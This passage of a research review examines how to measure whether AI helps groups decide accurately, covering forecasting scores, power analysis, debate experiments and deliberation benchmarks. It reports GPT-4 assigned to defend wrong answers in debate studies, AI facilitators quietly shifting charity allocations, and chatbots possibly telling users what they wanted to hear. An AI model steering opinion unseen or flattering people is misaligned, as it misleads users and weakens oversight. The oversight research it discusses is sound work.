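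Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects scores published in 2024 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the forecasts of a human crowd. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) reported a score of 0.227 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from a prediction market. That is much worse than the earlier model's score, but the questions were different. The paper puts superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions, which is also worse than their ForecastBench score.

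To compare an AI with the people in an experiment, researchers have to test it on the same questions. Ming did this in 2026 and found that access to AI improved people's forecasts only slightly, and that their average error was still more than twice that of the models alone.

This is why the AI-alone baseline matters more than it used to. In the 2024 figures, the AI forecast no better than ordinary people, so a group that did better with AI than without it would probably have beaten the AI too. If the AI is now much better than the people, they can improve a lot just by copying some of its answers. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Ming's study was small and its questions may have suited the models, but researchers can't rule out copying without measuring the AI alone.

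Where a prediction market exists, its price is another useful baseline. According to *Foresight Arena*, heavily traded markets are usually close to calibrated and leave forecasters very little room to do better. An AI with web access could look up the price, so researchers should report how well the price alone would have done.

### Correct members, majorities and whole groups

When a question has one right option, researchers can count how many individuals chose it, how many groups had a majority for it, or how many groups chose it unanimously. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time, independently. In the second row of the table, they learn nothing from their discussion, and all adopt the view of one member chosen at random.

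| | Individuals correct | Majorities correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| Everyone copies one member | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Unanimous correctness nearly triples, although nobody's judgment has improved and the majority has become slightly less accurate. The unanimous measure in the hiring experiment has the same weakness, since it can rise without anyone's judgment improving.

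Even without discussion, the human baseline depends on the choice of measure. Xu and colleagues found that individual raters were right 43.5% of the time, while the majority of raters on each question was right 49.9% of the time. The AI therefore led individual raters by 25 points and the majority by 19. It would be best to report all of these measures, since they only require everyone to vote privately.

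### Counting the facts that members state

Researchers usually measure how an AI affected a discussion by counting the facts that people mentioned. Someone has to decide whether "A looks great on paper" counts as mentioning a fact about A's publications. Córdova and colleagues coded 3,655 messages by hand, and two people independently coded 22% of the transcripts for each message's purpose, such as giving specific information or agreeing on a candidate.

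They measured the coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two coders each label 20% of messages as agreement with a choice, their labels will match by chance 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). If they match on 90% of the messages, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

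In the hiring experiment, kappa was highest, at 0.79, for messages that gave specific information. It was lowest, at 0.66, for messages that agreed on a choice, the category in which the AI had its largest effect. Random coding errors would tend to hide such an effect. The greater danger is that a coder makes different errors in groups with and without AI, which could create a false effect.

That danger also applies when a language model does the coding, which is much cheaper than using human coders. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the facts stated in ordinary discussions but 98% in discussions where an AI facilitator has encouraged people to name each attribute clearly. If both groups state 15 facts, the model will count 13.5 in one and 14.7 in the other. The researchers would report a false gain of 1.2 facts, which is substantial compared with the 2.9 additional facts in the host-city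 experiment. They should compare the model's coding with human coding separately for each condition. A second model is a weaker check because it may misread the same messages.

They also need to decide whose messages to count. If the AI repeats a fact in its summary, or people read facts from its screen, as they did with Alex, a higher count does not mean people shared more of what they knew.

### How many groups an experiment needs

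The hiring experiment had 138 people in each condition, but only 46 groups. Members of a group hear the same arguments and influence one another, so their final answers are not independent pieces of evidence. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the number of people has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

to find how many independent answers they are worth. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.6, 138 people are worth about 63. If everyone in a group always gave the same answer, they would be worth 46. Córdova and colleagues avoided the problem by counting each group once when they analysed accuracy. Researchers who treated every participant as independent would report results that looked more certain than they were.

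The number of groups needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose the share of correct groups is p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₂ − p₁)².

| Rise in correct groups | Groups needed per condition |
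|---|---|
| 32.6% to 56.5%, as in the hiring experiment | about 67 |
| 30% to 40% | about 356 |

With 46 groups per condition, the hiring experiment had only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. A difference had to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. If the AI's true effect were 10 points, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant estimate would have been at least double the true effect. Significant results from small experiments therefore tend to overstate the effect.

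When the researchers pooled the two AI conditions, the evidence for an effect was stronger (p = 0.009). But they compared both conditions with the same 46 groups. If those groups were unusually bad at the task, both measured gains would be too large, so the matching results are not two independent confirmations.

With about 70 groups per condition, the host-city experiment was also too small to show whether facilitation has a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to about 55%. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 40% with groups of five would take about 3,560 people for just two conditions.

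Excluding groups can bias a result even when the researchers chose the exclusion rules in advance. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups but did not report how many came from each condition. In 42 of them, at least one member did not cast a final vote. Those groups could not have voted unanimously for the right candidate, so it would be reasonable to count them as failures. How that would affect the result depends on how many of them were in each condition.

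| Excluded groups, all counted as failures | No AI | Each AI condition |
|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| 16 from each condition | 15 of 62 (24%) | 26 of 62 (42%) |
| 4 without AI, 22 from each AI condition | 15 of 50 (30%) | 26 of 68 (38%) |

The last row is a deliberately unfavourable guess, but it could happen if the AI's messages annoyed some people into leaving. A count of exclusions by condition would show whether this is a concern. The baseball trial left out forecasts too close to call, but this made little difference. For the questions about winners, it left out three in each condition, and counting them as wrong would reduce the gap from the published 16.4 points to 15.5.

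Comparisons with the AI alone can require even more data, because the differences are often small. In the earlier example, the group corrected four of the AI's errors but made two of its correct answers wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If those rates held, researchers would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the group was better than the AI, even if the questions were independent. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study, with 952 questions, had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they found.

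## Whether the results hold for questions whose answers cannot be checked

Researchers can measure accuracy only when they have an answer key, but people most want help with questions whose answers nobody present can check. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from puzzles with known answers, past cases, and events whose outcomes were known by the time of scoring.

Whether an answer can be checked matters because groups discuss hard questions differently when a member who is right can prove it.

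### Being right and being able to show it

In 1980 Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, where group members can demonstrate that an answer is correct, from judgmental tasks, where they can only try to agree. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, give algebra as an example of an intellective task and jury decisions as a judgmental one. Many tasks fall between the two, so psychologists describe tasks by how demonstrable their answers are.

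An answer is demonstrable if group members agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to derive the answer with it. At least one member must also know the answer, and the others must be able to recognise that it is correct. According to *The more the merrier?*, a group that meets these conditions is likely to reach the right answer even if only one member knows it, a pattern known as "truth wins". If the others cannot recognise the right answer, a mistaken majority may stay mistaken. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion*, where truth wins, the strength of an argument predicts whether it persuades the majority, but the speaker's confidence does not.

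In the earlier estimates from Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, 58% of groups would succeed if truth wins, but only 16% if the majority does.

Laughlin classifies a question by whether group members can demonstrate the right answer to one another, so a question can be judgmental even if it has a right answer. Jury decisions, for example, count as judgmental even though the defendant either committed the crime or did not.

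| Question | Is there a right answer? | Could a member prove it to the others? | When can researchers score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate has the most exceptional ratings? | Yes | Yes, once they have pooled the ratings | At once |
| Is this medical claim true? (asked of people without medical training) | Yes | Seldom | At once, with an expert's key |
| Will this company default within a year? | Yes | No | In a year |
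| How should the city divide its budget? | None that everyone accepts | No | Never |

Most hidden-profile experiments belong in or near the first row. The hiring groups had a rule for choosing and collectively held all the ratings, so pooling the ratings made the answer clear. The host-city groups had the facts but no agreed way to weigh them. A committee forecasting a default does not even have all the facts, because some of the events that will decide the outcome have not happened yet. If its members share everything they know, they may move from a 30% chance of default to a better-founded 45%, but nobody can use that information to show that 45% is right.

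An AI that draws out facts should therefore help most in the first row, where the facts alone almost determine the answer. In the lower rows, the group must also judge how much weight each fact deserves, and a persuasive speaker can more easily mislead it. Much of the optimism about groups is also based on problems like those in the first row. Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, reports that cooperative groups beat individuals on a wide range of problems, but the book deals mainly with tasks that have demonstrable solutions.

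### Two experts arguing before a judge

Experiments on AI debate come closer to the second row. Two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less about the question than they do. The judge cannot check the answer but can see whether one side has refuted the other. Supporters of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend, so that the better-supported answer usually wins. That would make the answer more demonstrable, in Laughlin's terms.

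*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Each session had one judge, who had not read the story. The experts had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, one expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

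| Experts | Judge correct after debate | Judge correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly university debaters | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped when the experts were people (p = 0.04), but not when they were AIs. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as people did and repeated much of it. When it had to defend a wrong answer alone, it argued so poorly that judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

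Those AI results are out of date, because current models argue far better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI could persuade people better than champion debaters could. Michael and colleagues expect debate to become more useful as experts become more skilled, because replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. But they compared only two levels of skill, and the more skilled experts were human.

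The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from an expert who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent knows the same story and wants to win, so he has good reason to bring that evidence up. Debate is a more reliable way to bring out a fact than questioning the person who holds it, but only if the opponent also knows it.

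The judges also had two advantages that people with hard-to-verify questions usually lack. They could trust the quotations, and they learned the right answer after every session, so they could improve with practice.

### Advice from an AI that may be wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 rather than fiction. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person individually judged whether claims were true, first without AI and then after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The adviser again had to argue for a randomly chosen side.

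Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, against 60.0% after hearing the single adviser. The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2), so it is not yet clear that debate helps the people whose general beliefs most needed correcting. Debate also made the judges' Brier score much better, moving it from 0.335 to 0.231, but this is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

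The published counts show how much the comparison depends on the adviser's accuracy.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer (calculated) | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer (calculated) | 61% | 37% |
| All sessions with one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The single adviser did so poorly because it was wrong about half the time by design. If people reacted to it the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched or beaten the debate. A real AI gives the answer it rates most likely, and on many subjects that answer is right far more than 70% of the time. Debate could still be worthwhile, because it should protect people better when the AI is wrong. But these experiments do not show that debate beats ordinary advice from a good model.

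Recchia and colleagues used ordinary advice as their baseline in *Confirmation bias*. In their main experiment, 106 people worked separately on 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check its answer.

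People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so even after doing research, people did about as well as if they had accepted every answer it gave.

They also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

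That inference is weak when the searcher is not an expert. Suppose she is initially 75% confident that the AI is right, and would find a contradiction in 20% of the cases where it is wrong and never where it is right. If she finds none, her confidence should rise to only 79%. If she finds one, it should fall to zero. Across many wrong answers, someone who weighed the evidence properly would therefore lose confidence on average, whereas the participants gained confidence.

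Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. People in hidden-profile experiments judge new facts by their first preference in much the same way, but here the preference came from an AI. It is unclear how much of the error came from the AI, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, and there was no comparison group that researched the questions without seeing it. All of GPT-4's wrong answers came from 12 questions, and the websites people found may have been misleading on those 12.

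In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with an AI that was right 75% of the time when it answered alone. They scored 69% after the chat alone, and 73% if they had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that reading both arguments raised accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong, although it gave no overall advantage. This fits the results from debate, and reading both arguments is an easy precaution for any group that consults an AI.

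The researchers also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people were more often right after shorter conversations, and most often right when they had not talked to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Such a strategy can improve accuracy even if nobody detects an error in the model's reasoning, but the gain disappears once the model can correctly answer every question that the people can.

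### One judge is not a group

In all these experiments, each person judged alone. The three-member panels that became less accurate after discussing a debate were made up of AI models. So little research covers both group discussion and judges who cannot check an AI's answer, even though AISI lists discussion among raters as an open question.

A group might do better than one judge. If each of four people had an independent 20% chance of finding the contradiction, at least one of them would find it 59% of the time. That person could then show it to the others by sending them the page. But if all four have already seen the AI's answer, they may run the same searches and stop at the same point, so their chances would not be independent. Anyone who did find the contradiction would also face three colleagues who agree with one another and with the AI.

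### What agreement and preference can show

Some experimenters avoid needing an answer key by choosing questions that have no right answer, but they then have to measure something other than accuracy.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports Google DeepMind experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide money among charities. Each group did this three times, with different charities and a different kind of facilitation each time. Members proposed a division privately, talked for five minutes, and then proposed another. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second compared a facilitator that mainly summarised, one that looked for problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

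Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, because the median group had a perfect agreement score after talking. The researchers had also promised that groups with more agreement would have more influence over a real donation of $7,200, so people had good reason to agree with or without an AI.

People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

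The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers think the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. These comparisons were exploratory. If the significance test treated the three members of a group as independent, it also overstated how certain the differences were, because most groups ended in near-total agreement.

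Because the answer cannot be checked, nobody can tell whether this shift was an improvement or a mistake. The experiment does show that a facilitator can move a group's decision without changing its agreement score, so a group that cannot check its answer should not take stable agreement as a sign that the AI had no influence.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system designed to produce agreement. It drafts a group statement from participants' separately written opinions, then revises the draft in response to their criticisms. Its developers measured whether participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and whether participants' views moved closer together.

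Those goals are sensible for a dispute about values, but meeting them is poor evidence that a group has its facts right. In the earlier example of a hidden profile, each of the three members knows four merits of B and only two of A. A statement recommending B would fit what each of them believes, so all three could endorse it warmly. A mediator that fully met those goals would leave all three satisfied with the wrong option.

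### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses opinion changes in deliberative polls as a more ambitious substitute for an answer key. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues asked whether talking to an AI changes people's opinions in the same direction as the poll did.

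In one study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Some discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated, both for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association.

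Deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations did neither. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone from the other party is less likely to do, but did not test this.

The benchmark compares an AI's influence on opinion with that of the polls, so it does not measure accuracy. If the polls moved people towards a mistake, an AI would score well by doing the same. The benchmark also compares a group process with private chats, so it cannot show how an AI affects a discussion among several people.

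Hewitt and colleagues defend the polls as a fair procedure and do not claim that they reveal the truth. People who disagree about taxes may agree that hearing opponents and balanced experts is a legitimate way to change one's mind, even though they will never agree on which way an AI should move opinion. Participants also learn relevant facts and change their views by their own judgment, for reasons they accept.

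This is a good reply to the charge that the standard is arbitrary, and for the city budget there may be nothing better, but it is weaker where a right answer exists. Knowing more usually helps, but people can still choose badly, as the host-city groups did. Briefing materials also give everyone the same information. If the organisers leave out a crucial fact, few participants, if any, will know it, and small-group discussion does not reliably spread such facts.

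Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into the materials, that the results come only from the United States, and that old polls become outdated. They also accept that an AI could sometimes influence people for the better by giving them information the poll lacked, and that the benchmark would count this against the AI. They therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and they treat a large divergence from them as a reason to investigate.

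### Waiting, asking experts and planting errors

When a question has a right answer, researchers have better options than measuring agreement. The simplest is to wait until the outcomes of many forecasts are known, then use a Brier score to measure how accurate the forecasters were.

By the time a one-year forecast can be checked, developers will probably have replaced the AI that helped to make it. Researchers therefore favour questions that resolve quickly, such as who will win a baseball game, but these may not resemble the questions people care about. Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. A bank that refuses a loan because it expects the company to default never learns whether the company would have repaid it, so the bank can discover mistakes only in the loans it made.

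Experts can supply an answer key sooner. Experts had checked the verdicts on the COVID-19 claims against scientific articles, and domain experts had verified the answers about surgery and law. But experts make mistakes too. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards whether the official answers were correct, and estimated from the replies that a judge could score at most about 92.5%. They had told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as right, which is fair for an experiment but means that the score measures agreement with the author.

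Suppose an expert writes the answer key and gets 8 of 100 questions wrong. A group that answered every question correctly would score 92%, while a group that always gave the expert's answer would score 100%. These errors do little harm when groups are right 60% of the time. They become a serious problem when an AI is more accurate than the expert, because the key then marks the AI wrong on the questions where it could correct the expert.

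Researchers can also plant errors, for example by inserting a fault into a working program and testing whether groups with an AI find it more often than groups without one. Because the researchers know where the fault is, nobody has to understand the rest of the program to check whether a group found it. They must also count how often groups reject sound programs, since a group that rejected every program would catch every fault.

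A weakness of testing with planted errors is that they may differ from real ones. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 defend wrong answers without an opponent, its deliberate falsehoods were so clumsy that judges spotted them more easily than they recognised the truth. An AI that makes a genuine mistake may give no such signs. The frequency of errors also matters. AISI points out that people have trouble staying attentive when nearly all the work they audit is fine. A group that finds 80% of the faults when half the programs have one may do much worse when one in a hundred does.

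### Checking whether answers agree with one another

Some sets of answers cannot all be right, even when there is no answer key. A committee that gives a company a 20% chance of defaulting within six months and a 15% chance within a year has made a mistake, because the year includes those six months. AISI wants experiments on whether small changes in what judges see lead to large changes in their conclusions.

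Researchers can find a minimum error rate without knowing the correct answers by giving the same yes-or-no questions to pairs of separate groups. When two groups disagree, exactly one is wrong, so if a share d of the pairs disagree, the groups' overall error rate is at least d/2. For example, if they disagree on 30% of questions, the groups are wrong at least 15% of the time. The error rate can be as high as 1 − d/2, because groups that agree may both be wrong.

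Consistency checks can expose errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. When groups disagree on 30% of questions, their error rate could be as high as 85%. If an AI cuts disagreement from 30% to 10%, the minimum error rate falls from 15% to 5%, but the actual rate could still rise, because the groups may now be making the same mistakes. An AI that gives every group the same advice will make their answers more consistent whether or not the advice is good. A hidden profile has the same effect without any AI, since group after group will choose the same wrong option.

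### Looking for answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people gave than the crowd predicted.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a program will run. Sixty-five say yes. The other 35 say no because they have noticed a fault in a rarely used component. Those who say yes see nothing wrong and expect 90% of people to agree. Those who say no realise that the fault is easy to miss, so they expect 70% to say yes.

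| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 65% | 35% |
| Average prediction | 83% | 17% |

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70%, or 83%. "No" is therefore more popular than people expected, so the method chooses it, although a vote would have chosen "yes". The method works because people who know something unusual often know that most others don't know it. Their predictions reflect this, so they don't have to prove anything to the majority.

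The method fails when a mistaken minority knows it is a minority. Suppose 10% of people believe a false rumour and expect 15% to share their belief, while everyone else expects 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 6%, below the actual 10%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method selects it as the correct answer. The mathematical case for the method depends on people having different evidence but interpreting it sensibly, which nobody can confirm from the answers.

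It also fails in the hardest hidden profiles, where nobody votes for the best option at first, because a vote share of zero cannot exceed any predicted share. In those cases, the group would still have to exchange facts.

The method could work alongside discussion, but only if at least some members start with the right answer and everyone gives their answers and predictions before the discussion begins. Once members have heard one another's views, their predictions will match the actual votes, so no answer will be more popular than predicted. Three or five people are also too few for the percentages to mean much. An organisation would have to put the question to a larger crowd and keep the AI's answer from them until they had replied.
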